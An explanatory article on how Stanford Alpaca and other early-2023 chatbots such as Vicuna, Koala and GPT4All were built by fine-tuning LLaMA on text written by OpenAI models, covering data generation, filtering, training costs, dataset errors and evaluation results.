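# Stanford Alpaca and the 2023 Wave of Models Trained on ChatGPT Outputs

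## What made it possible to copy ChatGPT cheaply in early 2023?

Stanford Alpaca is a language model that Taori, Gulrajani and six colleagues at Stanford University released on 13 March 2023. They started from LLaMA, a model Meta had announced less than three weeks earlier, and trained it for three more hours on 52,000 pairs of requests and answers from a model made by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In the team's preliminary test, Alpaca followed instructions about as well as OpenAI's model. *Alpaca*, the post that announced the model, puts the total cost below $600. Within a month, several other groups had released chatbots built in a similar way.

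Taori and colleagues named two obstacles to building a model like ChatGPT on an academic budget: getting a strong pretrained language model and getting good examples of instructions with their answers. In mid-2022, a university lab had no easy way to get either. By March 2023, it could get the model from Meta and the examples from OpenAI, although OpenAI had not intended to supply them.

### Base models and instruction tuning

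Developers first train a language model on an enormous amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The result is called a base model. It writes by predicting a token, adding it to the text and predicting again. Everything it has learned is stored in its weights (also called parameters), the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and train it further.

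A base model continues text, so it may not answer a question it is given. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, gave an example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). When asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 base model, might start on gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it predicts how a random web page would continue. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 with further training, began its reply: "People went to the Moon, and they took pictures of what they saw".

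That further training is instruction tuning, a form of fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a small, chosen dataset. Here the dataset pairs requests with good answers. A pair can be as short as the request "Explain the Moon landing to a 6-year-old" and the answer "People went to the Moon, and they took pictures of what they saw."

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI got its pairs of prompts and answers. The company hired 40 contractors, who wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked competing outputs for a larger set of prompts, and OpenAI used the rankings to train the model further by reinforcement learning. The contractors preferred the tuned 175-billion-parameter model to plain GPT-3 of the same size about 85% of the time, and they even preferred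 a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) offered an explanation for why so little training changed GPT-3 so much. Tuning "unlocks" abilities that the model already had but that users struggled to draw out with clever prompts. It could not have added much that was new, since it used less than 2% of the computing power and data that had gone into the original training. If that is right, the base model is the expensive part of a chatbot, and training it to respond like one is cheap for anybody who has the examples.

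### What universities were missing

The examples were hard to get. OpenAI's prompts came mostly from its own customers, who typed them into a test page for its models, and universities had no such customers. Researchers had public collections such as FLAN and T0, which rewrote standard academic language tests as instructions. Ouyang and colleagues tuned GPT-3 on each and compared the results with a baseline GPT-3 tuned only on the contractors' answers. The contractors preferred the T0 version to that baseline about 27% of the time and the FLAN version about 30%, compared with 73% for InstructGPT. The collections were a poor match for what customers asked for. About 46% of customers' requests were for free writing, and under 4% were for classification.

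Writing better examples by hand was slow. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, complained that such data was costly to collect and that human writers tended to stick to a few popular tasks. They had a language model write both the instructions and the answers, starting from 175 human-written examples. They tried this on plain GPT-3, which tended to produce irrelevant, repetitive text and did not stop where it should. After tuning on its own output, GPT-3 scored 39.9 on a test of unseen tasks, up from 6.8, and nearly matched the first InstructGPT's 40.8. Because GPT-3 had written the examples itself, they can hardly have contained knowledge that it lacked. The tuning taught it to answer instructions. Alpaca's developers would later use the same method but have a better model write the examples.

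Outsiders also lacked a strong base model. OpenAI had not released GPT-3's weights, and Google had not released those of its strongest models. A few large models, such as OPT, GPT-NeoX and BLOOM, could be downloaded, but Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) judged in *LLaMA* that none of them came near the leading closed models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects where random guessing scores 25%, GPT-NeoX scored 33.6% and the 30-billion-parameter OPT scored 26.1%, while GPT-3 scored 43.9% and Google's largest model scored 69.3%.

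### Learning from a teacher's text

Training one model on another's output is older than chatbots. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, called it distillation, and they had in mind a company shrinking its own large model, the teacher, into a small one, the student, that would be cheaper to run. Their student learned from the teacher's probabilities. A network that sorts images gives each possible class i a score zᵢ and turns the scores into probabilities:

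qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the "temperature", normally 1. Raising it flattens the distribution, so very small probabilities become large enough to learn from. The student then adjusts its probabilities to match the teacher's.

Much of what the student learns comes from the probabilities the teacher gives to wrong answers. Given a picture of a BMW, a teacher assigns "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but one many times higher than it assigns "carrot", which shows the student something about which things the teacher treats as similar. Hinton and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors. A smaller one made 146 when trained in the ordinary way, but 74 when it also had to match the large one's probabilities. In another experiment, they removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected a single setting, the student still recognised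 98.6% of the 3s in the test.

A language model works in the same way, with every token in its vocabulary as a possible class. Strict distillation would therefore train the student on the teacher's probability for every possible next token, at every step of an answer. Suppose the text so far is "People went to the", and the teacher assigns 90% to "Moon", 4% to "lunar" and the rest to thousands of other tokens. Strict distillation would use all of those probabilities, but the teacher's finished sentence shows only "Moon".

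Training on the finished sentence is imitation. For a request x and an answer made up of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, the student minimises

−Σₜ log q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

which is to say that it raises the probability it gives to each token the teacher actually chose, given the request and the answer so far. This is ordinary fine-tuning, with a machine as the author of the answers. It wastes information, though less fatally than it may seem. If the teacher picks its tokens at random according to its probabilities, then over enough answers "Moon" turns up 90% of the time and "lunar" 4%, and the student is pulled towards the same numbers it would have received directly. It just needs many more examples to get there.

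Text is also convenient for copying because a student model of any size, design or vocabulary can learn from it, and because it can be saved and passed on to people who never used the teacher model. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that companies put models like ChatGPT behind an API, a paid interface through which a program sends requests and receives text, and that users cannot see the model's training data, design or next-token probabilities. Those precautions prevent strict distillation but not imitation, because a chatbot has to return text to be useful. People had already posted so many ChatGPT conversations online, on sites such as ShareGPT, that Gudibande and colleagues could collect their broadest dataset for free, without using the API.

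Since 2023 people have often said "distillation" for both methods. The 2023 copies used imitation.

### LLaMA's release and leak

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters. The standard advice for getting the best model from a given training budget was to train a 10-billion-parameter model on about 200 billion tokens of text. Meta trained its 7-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run afterwards. A small model is also cheaper for others to fine-tune. The 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most tests at less than a tenth of the size, and it ran on a single GPU.

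The smallest version of LLaMA, which Alpaca was built on, was less impressive. It scored 35.1% on MMLU, well below GPT-3 and barely above GPT-NeoX, but it came close to GPT-3 on several tests of common sense. Its appeal was that it performed this well at about a third of GPT-NeoX's size.

Most of what Meta gave away was computing time. Training the 7-billion-parameter model took 82,432 GPU-hours. Taori and colleagues fine-tuned it in three hours on eight GPUs of the same type, or 24 GPU-hours, about 1/3,400 as many as Meta used.

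Meta meant to restrict access to LLaMA. *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) set out a noncommercial research licence, with access "on a case-by-case basis" for researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry. According to The New York Times (2023), LLaMA still went to 4,000 researchers outside the company, and Meta soon had more than 100,000 requests.

Then someone leaked a copy of LLaMA by posting a torrent, a file that lets users download data from one another without a central server, on the message board 4chan. The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* (2023) gives the date as 3 March, a week after Meta began taking requests. Tech Newsday's *Meta’s LLaMA leaks* (2023) says it was a Thursday evening, presumably the day before. Meta did not deny the leak. In a statement quoted in Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, it acknowledged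 that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended its release strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness. The company was already filing takedown requests. On 8 March, Guzman's *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* (2023) reported that Meta would continue open research despite the leak.

The word "leak" was disputed. In a U.S. Senate letter (2023) to Mark Zuckerberg that June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley put it in quotation marks and argued that, with so few protections, Meta should have known the model would spread. Their argument is fair, since the model had thousands of recipients and anyone could copy the file.

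The leak mattered less to universities than to everyone else, because academic groups could apply to Meta for access to LLaMA. Taori and colleagues thanked the company for releasing the model. Hobbyists and companies that Meta had not approved could not get it until someone leaked it on 4chan. In a memo that SemiAnalysis published in May 2023, a Google engineer described the leak as the moment the open-source community got "their first really capable foundation model". The engineer also noted that LLaMA came with no instruction tuning, so the newcomers still needed a teacher model whose outputs they could train it on.

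### The OpenAI models that served as teachers

Developers could choose from three models to generate their training data. The first, which Alpaca used, was text-davinci-003, a successor to InstructGPT rather than ChatGPT itself. OpenAI released it on 28 November 2022, the date of Leike's remarks in The Decoder's *GPT-3.5*. Anyone with an OpenAI account could use it. Techzine gave the price as $0.02 per 1,000 tokens, so a dollar bought 50,000 tokens, or about 37,000 words.

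ChatGPT followed two days later, but only as a website. People could copy its answers by hand, but there was no official way for a program to request them in bulk. On 1 March 2023, OpenAI opened an API to the model behind it, gpt-3.5-turbo, for $0.002 per 1,000 tokens, a tenth of the older model's price, as The Decoder (2023) reported. LLaMA's weights appeared on 4chan the same week, apparently by coincidence.

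GPT-4, the strongest of the three, came out on 14 March 2023, the day after Alpaca. OpenAI offered it to paying ChatGPT subscribers and, through the API, to developers on a waiting list. These limits slowed copiers very little. By 6 April, 41 days after Meta announced LLaMA, a group at Microsoft Research had published a LLaMA model trained on GPT-4's answers.

| Model | Group | Released in 2023 | Base model | Source of the data |
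|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Stanford University | 13 March | LLaMA 7B | text-davinci-003, through the API |
| GPT4All | Nomic AI, a start-up | Late March | LLaMA 7B | gpt-3.5-turbo, through the API |
| Vicuna | LMSYS, a group from UC Berkeley and other universities | 30 March | LLaMA 13B | ChatGPT conversations from ShareGPT |
| Koala | UC Berkeley | 3 April | LLaMA 13B | ChatGPT conversations from the web, plus open datasets |
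| LLaMA-GPT4 | Microsoft Research | 6 April | LLaMA 7B | GPT-4's answers to Alpaca's instructions |

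## How was Alpaca built for less than $600?

The Stanford team paid OpenAI less than $500 for the data and spent less than $100 renting GPUs to train the model. Neither figure covers the base model, which Meta had paid for, or the development of self-instruct, Wang and colleagues' method for producing the data. The team shortened that method and used it with a better teacher model.

### The original method

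Each of the 175 human-written tasks that self-instruct starts from has an instruction, an answer, and sometimes an input. One asks for a haiku using a given word, and the input is "summer".

Plain GPT-3 could continue a list but could not follow a request for more tasks, so the researchers showed it eight numbered instructions, six from the human-written seeds and two that GPT-3 had produced earlier, and let it continue from number nine. They used a second prompt, with 31 worked examples, to have GPT-3 label each new task as a classification task or not, and a third to have it write the inputs and answers. For most tasks GPT-3 wrote the input first. For classification tasks it wrote the answer first and then a matching input, because otherwise it kept producing inputs with the same answer. When the task was to spot grammatical errors, for instance, it usually wrote grammatical sentences.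 The researchers then filtered out near-duplicates and obvious failures and added the remaining instructions to the pool that supplied examples for the next prompts.

Wang and colleagues generated 52,445 instructions with 82,439 answers this way, for about $600. One of them checked a sample of 200 and found that 92% of the instructions made sense, but only 58% of the answers were acceptable. So they had text-davinci-003 rewrite all the answers, trained GPT-3 on the new version, and got a model that did 10% better in their human evaluation. This was already most of the idea behind Alpaca, for which Taori and colleagues had text-davinci-003 write the instructions too, and trained a much smaller model on the result.

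### Stanford's shorter version

Because text-davinci-003 could follow instructions, the Stanford team could tell it what they wanted. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) reproduced their prompt on the day of the release in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*. The team asked for 20 varied tasks in English, each with a different verb and an answer under 100 words, and ruled out anything a language model cannot do, such as waking somebody at 5pm. Three complete seed tasks follow, numbered 1 to 3, and the prompt ends where the fourth instruction should begin.

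The generation code in the Stanford Alpaca repository picks those three seeds at random for every prompt. It stops the model at number 20, so one prompt can produce at most 16 new tasks (numbers 4 to 19), each with its input and answer. It also blocks the end-of-text token so that the model doesn't finish early.

The code then filters what comes back. It drops instructions of three words or fewer and those of more than 150. It also drops any that contain words such as "image", "video", "map" or "music", since a text model could not be expected to handle them, and any that begin "Write a program", a phrase the model had a habit of adding where it made little sense. To catch near-duplicates, it compares each new instruction with every seed and every instruction already accepted, using a score called ROUGE-L:

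F = 2 × LCS / (m + n)

Here m and n are the lengths of the two instructions in words, and LCS is the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order, with or without gaps. The code rejects any instruction that scores above 0.7. Suppose the seven-word instruction "Generate a haiku using the following word" is already in the set. "Write a haiku using the following word" shares six of its words in order, so it scores 12/14, or 0.86, and is rejected. "Write a haiku about the following season" shares four, so it scores 0.57 and is kept. The test takes little compute, but it measures only wording, so two instructions for the same task in different words both pass.

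The finished dataset is a 21.7 MB file with 52,002 records. Each record has an instruction and an answer, and about 40% also have an input.

| | Self-instruct | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| Model that wrote the data | GPT-3 (davinci) | text-davinci-003 |
| Examples in the prompt | 8 instructions, 2 of them machine-written | 3 complete tasks, all human-written |
| Prompts needed | Separate ones for instructions, task type and answers | One for everything |
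| Answers per instruction | 1.6 on average | 1 |
| Instructions | 52,445 | 52,002 |
| Cost of the data | About $600 | Less than $500 |

In the repository's README, the Stanford Alpaca team listed five changes to self-instruct: a new teacher model, a new prompt, larger batches, no separate treatment of classification tasks, and one answer per instruction. Changing the teacher did not save money directly, because the new model cost the same as GPT-3, $0.02 per 1,000 tokens. It helped indirectly, because a model that could follow a page of requirements could do in one step what had taken GPT-3 three steps.

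Most of the saving came from sending fewer prompts. OpenAI charged for the text it received as well as the text it returned, so every prompt that repeated a long list of examples cost money. Wang and colleagues needed at least two further prompts for each instruction after GPT-3 had written it, one for the task type and one for the answer, which makes more than 100,000 prompts for the whole dataset. At 16 tasks a prompt, Stanford could in principle have managed with about 3,250. Dropping the classification step removed one whole round of prompts. Batching spread the cost of the instructions and examples over 16 tasks, and asking for a single answer meant that the team did not pay for second and third answers to the same instruction. (The README gives the original method's rate as two or three answers per instruction, but Wang and colleagues' own totals work out at 1.6.)

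The shortcuts could have made the data worse. Without the answer-first step, nothing prevented the model from producing one label too often, and the prompts no longer included the machine-written examples that Wang and colleagues had added for variety. But the team found in a preliminary study that its data was much more diverse than the original. Choosing the seeds at random probably helped, because 175 tasks can form almost 880,000 different sets of three.

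### Checking the data bill

OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* confirms the price of text-davinci-003, $0.02 per 1,000 tokens, so $500 bought 25 million tokens.

The dataset is far smaller than that. *Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Huerta-Enochian, 2024) reports 4,376,482 tokens, with an average of 13.4 per instruction, 6.3 per input and 64.5 per answer. Generating them once with text-davinci-003 would have cost about $88. The requirements and three examples in each prompt make up roughly 600 tokens, so 3,250 prompts would add about $40. That puts the minimum near $130, though the estimate is approximate because OpenAI and LLaMA divide text into tokens differently.

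The rest of the money, if the team spent it, presumably went on trial runs and on tasks that the filters rejected. If the filters rejected two of every three tasks, for example, the bill would be nearly $400. The team published only an upper limit of $500, so the real cost may have been well below that, which makes it hard to judge the claim that the new pipeline "significantly reduced the cost". The reported cost fell from about $600 to under $500. Stanford got fewer answers for its money, but they were longer, and they contained about 60% more text in total.

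The same 25 million tokens would have cost $50 from gpt-3.5-turbo, which was already on sale at a tenth of the price.

### The training run

Before training, the code put each record into a fixed template. The seed tasks have the same fields as the records, so the haiku can show what one looked like:

| Part | Text | Does the model learn to write it? |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Below is an instruction that describes a task, paired with an input … Write a response that appropriately completes the request. | No |
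| Instruction | Generate a haiku using the following word: | No |
| Input | summer | No |
| Response | The chill, worming in / Shock, pleasure, bursting within / Summer tongue awakes | Yes |

The team used a shorter version of the template for training records without an input. The public demo used the same version, with the visitor's request as the instruction, so that new requests had the same format as those records.

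Training minimises the same sum as any imitation training, −Σₜ log q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁). Here x is everything in the template before the response. The model takes x as input but isn't trained to produce it, because only the response's tokens count towards the sum. A token that the model gives a probability of 0.9 adds 0.1 to the sum, while one given 0.01 adds 4.6, so the largest corrections come from places where the model would have written something else.

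Ignoring the prompt seems to have made little difference. Huerta-Enochian repeated the Alpaca experiment with the prompt tokens included in the sum at ten weights from 0 to 1, and found no significant effect on performance with Stanford's data. This result calls for some caution because the statistical model did not fit those runs well. A clear effect appeared only with a dataset whose answers were much shorter than its prompts.

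For the 7-billion-parameter model, the team used these settings:

- **Batch size, 128.** The computer works through 128 records, then adjusts all the weights once.
- **Learning rate, 2 × 10⁻⁵.** This controls how far each adjustment moves the weights. Meta had trained the base model with a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, 15 times as high. A low rate helps a model keep what it already knows.
- **Epochs, 3.** The model sees the whole dataset three times.
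- **Maximum length, 512 tokens.** The code cuts off anything longer. With an average of 84 tokens per record before the template, that can have affected only a few.

Training on 52,002 records in batches of 128 took about 406 adjustments per epoch, or roughly 1,220 for the whole run. The model trained on about 10 million answer tokens, counting repeats, or one for every 100,000 tokens in the base model's original training.

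Memory was a bigger obstacle than time. The README estimates that training required 7 × 4 × 4 = 112 GB. The 7 is the number of parameters in billions, the first 4 is the number of bytes per stored number, and the second 4 is how many numbers ordinary training keeps for each parameter: the weight itself, the gradient (the direction in which to change it), and two running averages of past gradients used by Adam, the usual optimiser. Nvidia's A100, which had the most memory of any GPU the team could easily rent, held 80 GB, so the team split these numbers across eight GPUs, with 14 GB on each plus working space. Few hobbyists had such machines, but LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added weights, cut the estimate to 28 GB and soon let many of them make copies of Alpaca.

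The fine-tuning run took 24 GPU-hours and cost less than $100, or at most $4.17 per GPU-hour. At that rate, the computing time that Touvron and colleagues reported for the base model would have cost about $340,000. The "less than $600" figure covers only the work of turning that base model into Alpaca.

Alpaca's training took 24 GPU-hours, more than it needed. Meta's training had processed about 12 million tokens per GPU-hour, and at that speed Alpaca's three passes over its data, including the prompt template, would have taken less than two GPU-hours. Taori and colleagues acknowledged that there was room for improvement. A few months later, *AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) reported training the same model on the same data in 80 minutes on four A100s, which is about 5 GPU-hours, or $22 at Stanford's rate.

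### Errors in the data

No one in this process checked whether the answers were right. The team filtered records by the wording of their instructions and trained on every record that passed. In *Alpaca Instruction Following Dataset*, the datasheet published with the data, the team conceded that some instructions might have no good answer and wrote that it did not plan to update the dataset.

According to ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama*, a catalogue of code projects, an engineer named Gene Ruebsamen opened a repository called AlpacaDataCleaned on 21 March, eight days after the release. *Donkii* (2023), a study of errors in such datasets, describes the cleaning as a mixture of manual and rule-based correction. The volunteers found wrong answers, invented facts, empty answers, several instructions run together, and instructions that made no sense. They also found requests to generate images, which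 the filter should have removed. It could miss these requests because its word list included "picture" and "draw" but not "photo" or "paint".

The stopping rule may have cut some answers short too. The code told OpenAI's API to stop at the characters "20.", which also occur at the end of any sentence that finishes with the year 2020. The code discarded an unfinished last task only when the model had reached its length limit, so an answer cut off at "2020." could have stayed in the data.

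The number of bad records depends on how strict the judge is. For *CoachLM* (2023), experts reviewed a random sample of 6,000, threw out 1,088 as unsuitable and revised 2,301 of the rest, so they rejected or revised more than half. But they had to meet a high standard, revising each faulty record until it scored at least 95 on their criteria, so some of the changes may have been polish. The work took 129 person-days. At that pace, the full dataset would have taken about 1,100, which would have cost far more than the rest of the project.

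Chen and colleagues had ChatGPT grade each answer's accuracy from 0 to 5. They kept only the 9,229 records that scored at least 4.5, under a fifth of the total, and concluded that most of the data was of low quality. That conclusion is harsh, because about 39,000 records, three-quarters of the dataset, scored 4 or more. But the smaller dataset produced a better chatbot. Three people compared answers from the two 13-billion-parameter versions on 160 prompts. They preferred the version trained on the selected records 63 times and the version trained on everything 33 times, with 64 ties. A random selection of the same size did worse than the chosen one, so the gain did not come just from using less data. On MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, the 7-billion-parameter model did better when trained on the full dataset, scoring 40.9% against 38.8% with the selection.

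These results help explain how a dataset with so many faults could produce a model that Stanford's graders preferred in 90 of 179 comparisons with the model that generated its training data. Wang and colleagues had noticed that even their faulty examples mostly had the right format or were partly correct, and they thought such examples could still teach a model to follow instructions. They had also found that GPT-3 improved little after the first 16,000 instructions, and Chen and colleagues needed only about 6,000 good records to match Alpaca, so Stanford had probably bought several times as much data as it needed.

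Later versions of the dataset often relied on OpenAI's newer models for the repairs. *Long Is More for Alignment* (2024) describes Recycled-Alpaca, for which researchers used a model such as ChatGPT to improve each of the 52,000 records. The maintainers of AlpacaDataCleaned merged in answers from GPT-4, and the average answer grew from 65 tokens to 163. Huerta-Enochian found that models trained on AlpacaDataCleaned did better than models trained on the original, but the improvement cannot be attributed to the corrections alone because the dataset also contained so much new text.

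## How were Vicuna, Koala and their contemporaries trained?

Stanford paid OpenAI for both the questions and the answers in Alpaca's dataset. Within three weeks of Alpaca's release, two teams based mainly at UC Berkeley had found a free source in conversations that ChatGPT users had posted on the web.

Most of these conversations came from ShareGPT, a browser extension that the developers Steven Tey and Dom Eccleston released in December 2022. People were posting screenshots of ChatGPT on social media, and a long conversation took several. ShareGPT added a button that turned the whole conversation into a web page with its own link. Voicebot.ai's *New ShareGPT Tool Turns ChatGPT Conversations into Sharable Links* reported more than 4,500 uses in the first few days. Programs could also download the conversations through a public interface, which ShareGPT later closed.

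The users' half of these conversations was valuable too, because it gave universities the real users' requests that they had lacked.

### Vicuna

LMSYS, the group behind Vicuna, fine-tuned LLaMA on about 70,000 ShareGPT conversations. According to LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), the conversations arrived as HTML, the code that tells a browser how to display a page. The team converted them back to markdown, a simpler notation for lists, headings and program code, because the model would otherwise have learned to write HTML tags. The team then filtered out some inappropriate or low-quality conversations and cut the long ones into segments.

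LMSYS described Vicuna's dataset as 40 times larger than Alpaca's. It was evidently comparing the amount of text, since the number of conversations was not much higher than Alpaca's 52,002 records. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives figures for a later version of Vicuna, which the same group trained on 125,000 conversations. ChatGPT's answers in these conversations averaged 373 tokens, compared with 65 in Alpaca's data, and a whole conversation averaged almost 3,000 tokens.

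Alpaca's training code cut off anything beyond 512 tokens, so LMSYS raised the limit to 2,048. This took much more memory, because a language model compares each token with all the earlier ones, and a text four times as long needs about 16 times as many comparisons. The team used two standard techniques to fit the longer texts in memory. Flash attention works through the comparisons in small blocks and never stores the full set. Gradient checkpointing discards many intermediate results during training and recalculates them later.

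Many conversations were still longer than the new limit and had to be split. The 125,000 conversations in the later version became 257,000 segments, about two each. A segment from the middle of a conversation might open with "make it shorter" when the text to be shortened was in the previous segment.

LMSYS also had to adapt the training objective, since Alpaca's covered one question and one answer. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go*, who trained LLaMA on a copy of the ShareGPT data, write the version for conversations as a sum over every token in the segment:

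L = −Σₜ mₜ log q(zₜ | z₁ … zₜ₋₁)

Here z₁, z₂ and so on are the tokens of the whole segment, both the user's and the chatbot's. The factor mₜ is 1 if the chatbot wrote token t and 0 if the user did, so only the chatbot's tokens count.

Suppose a user asks ChatGPT to explain the Moon landing and then writes "make it shorter". Training raises the probability the student model assigns to each token in both of ChatGPT's answers. The student predicts the second answer with the first request, the first answer and the follow-up as context, so it can learn that "it" means the explanation.

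LMSYS built its training code on Stanford's and, at least for the later version, kept the same batch size, learning rate and number of epochs. The original training took a day on eight A100s. LMSYS estimated that this would normally have cost about $500 for the 7-billion-parameter model and $1,000 for the 13-billion one. It paid about $140 and $300 by using spot instances, which are spare machines that cloud companies rent out at a discount but can take back at any time. When that happened, the team's software moved the job to another machine and resumed it. The larger model's training cost about $1.56 per GPU-hour, compared with at most $4.17 for Stanford's.

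### Koala

Koala came out four days after Vicuna, from another group at Berkeley. Geng, Gudibande and colleagues (2023), in *Koala*, explain that they wanted a small, high-quality dataset rather than as much text as they could collect. They started with about 60,000 ShareGPT conversations and removed repeated user queries and everything that was not in English, which left about 30,000. They added six public datasets:

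| Dataset | What it contains | Approximate size | Used for Koala-Distill? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | Conversations with ChatGPT | 30,000 | Yes |
| HC3 | 24,000 questions, answered by people and by ChatGPT | 60,000 human answers, 27,000 from ChatGPT | Yes |
| Alpaca | Instructions and answers from text-davinci-003 | 52,000 | No |
| Open Instruction Generalist (selected parts) | School mathematics, songs based on poems, dialogue based on plots | 30,000 | No |
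| Anthropic HH | Pairs of chatbot answers, with the one people preferred | 160,000 pairs | No |
| WebGPT | Questions with two answers each, scored by people | 20,000 pairs | No |
| OpenAI summarization | Pairs of summaries, with the one people preferred | 93,000 pairs | No |

The last three datasets contain bad answers as well as good ones, and ordinary fine-tuning would teach a student to imitate both. Geng and colleagues therefore added a marker to each example, such as "a helpful answer" or "an unhelpful answer", based on its human rating. The student learned q(y | x, marker), the probability of an answer given the request and the marker, instead of q(y | x). In tests, the team always gave it the positive marker, which steered it towards the kind of answer people preferred.

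The markers let the team train Koala on human ratings without reinforcement learning, the more complicated method OpenAI had used for InstructGPT. But the team gave the positive marker to every response in datasets without ratings, so Koala was trained to treat Alpaca's wrong answers as helpful.

Training Koala for two passes through the data took six hours on eight A100 GPUs. This typically cost less than $100 on cloud machines that the provider could reclaim. Koala's page on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, offers only a weight diff (the difference between Koala's weights and LLaMA's), so users needed a copy of LLaMA to rebuild the model.

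Geng and colleagues trained two versions of Koala. Koala-All used every dataset in the table, while Koala-Distill used only ShareGPT and HC3. In a blind comparison, about 100 crowd workers rated Koala-Distill's answers slightly higher, both on Alpaca's test questions and on 180 queries that real users had posted online. The researchers had expected the extra data to help and had already made Koala-All their main model. They warned that the difference might not be significant, but suggested that developers could perhaps train good assistants entirely on a stronger model's answers if the questions resembled what users would ask.

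The experiment supports that idea only weakly, because it did not separate machine-written answers from human ones. Koala-Distill's data included HC3's 60,000 human answers, about half of its examples, and the five datasets it left out included Alpaca's, which an OpenAI model had written. The team found that adding these five datasets did not improve Koala.

### GPT4All and the GPT-4 version of Alpaca's data

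Other developers still paid OpenAI for answers but no longer had a model write the questions. *GPT4All* (Anand, Nussbaum and colleagues, 2023) describes how the start-up Nomic AI sent about a million prompts to gpt-3.5-turbo between 20 and 26 March. The prompts came from three public collections: part of Open Instruction Generalist, programming questions from Stack Overflow, and P3, the collection of rewritten language tests used to train the T0 models.

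Nomic spent $500 on the API, about the same as the upper limit Stanford gave for the cost of its 52,002 examples. Nomic used a newer, cheaper model and did not have to pay for long prompts full of sample tasks.

More than half of the answers were of little use. Nomic first removed failed and malformed ones, leaving 806,199 pairs. It then viewed the rest in Atlas, its program for mapping large collections of text, which places similar examples close together. The P3 examples formed large, dense clumps. In a later paper, also called *GPT4All*, Anand and colleagues explained that many P3 prompts had produced one-word answers. A better teacher model would not have made these prompts more like real users' requests. Nomic dropped all the P3 examples and trained on the remaining 437,605 pairs.

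Nomic trained LLaMA 7B with LoRA for four epochs, which took eight hours on eight A100s and cost $100. Including failed attempts, it spent $800 on GPUs. It released the data, the code and the weights, along with a compressed version that stored each weight in four bits. At that size, seven billion weights take up about 3.5 GB, so people could run the model on a computer without a powerful GPU.

The original report allowed only research use, citing both LLaMA's licence and OpenAI's ban on using its outputs to build commercial competitors. Many users wanted a commercial version, so Nomic repeated the process with GPT-J, an older base model whose licence permitted commercial use, and called the result GPT4All-J. This avoided the restrictions in LLaMA's licence, but OpenAI's terms were still a problem because the answers still came from gpt-3.5-turbo.

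In *Instruction Tuning with GPT-4* (2023), Peng, Li and colleagues at Microsoft kept Alpaca's 52,000 instructions but replaced the answers with new ones from GPT-4, one per instruction. They trained LLaMA 7B on the results with Stanford's template and training schedule. They also used ChatGPT to translate the instructions into Chinese and GPT-4 to answer them in Chinese, then trained a second model on those answers.

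Because the instructions, base model and schedule stayed the same, this was a fairly clean test of the teacher's effect. Human raters found the new model more helpful than Alpaca in 54% of comparisons and less helpful in 20%. Some of the gain may have come from length, since GPT-4's answers were about two and a half times as long as the originals. A better teacher also could not fix bad instructions, and Peng and colleagues reused Stanford's unchanged, including those that made no sense.

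They also used GPT-4 as a judge. It scored answers from three models, including its own, from 1 to 10, and the team used the scores to train a small reward model, a program that predicts how good an answer is. For each pair of answers to a request x, training minimised

−log σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋))

where r is the predicted score, y₊ is the answer GPT-4 scored higher, y₋ is the other one, and σ converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1. If the reward model puts the better answer 2 points ahead, the loss is 0.13. If it puts the better answer 2 points behind, the loss is 2.13. The team used the reward model to rank five answers from the student to the same question, but did not yet train the student with it. OpenAI had paid contractors to rank answers for InstructGPT, and now its own model could do a version of the same work for other developers.

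### Comparing the datasets

| Model | Who wrote the questions | Who wrote the answers | Size | Form | Cost of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | text-davinci-003 | text-davinci-003 | 52,002 | Single questions | Less than $500 |
| LLaMA-GPT4 | text-davinci-003 | GPT-4 | 52,000 | Single questions | Not published |
| GPT4All | Public datasets | gpt-3.5-turbo | 437,605 | Prompts with answers | $500 |
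| Vicuna | ChatGPT users | ChatGPT | About 70,000 | Conversations | Nothing |

ShareGPT's conversations included follow-up questions, which Alpaca's data lacked, and covered a wide range of topics. Gudibande and colleagues compared each user query in their own ShareGPT-based dataset with the query most similar to it and found an average overlap in wording of 8%, against 61% for a collection of instructions based on standard language tests. But ShareGPT was not a fair sample of how people used ChatGPT. Its Chrome Web Store page invited people to share their "wildest ChatGPT conversations", and they presumably chose ones that were funny, impressive or useful, which would have raised the average quality.

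Training on follow-up questions seems to have mattered less than one might expect. Zheng and colleagues trained one 7-billion-parameter Vicuna on full conversations, another on only the first exchange of each, and a third on just 3,000 selected conversations. All three scored about 6 out of 10 on a test that included follow-up questions and was graded by GPT-4. Alpaca scored 4.5, although its dataset had almost as many tokens as the 3,000 selected conversations, so Vicuna's lead on this test did not depend on having more training text. Longer answers and a better teacher model are more likely explanations, especially since the selected conversations all included several answers from GPT-4.

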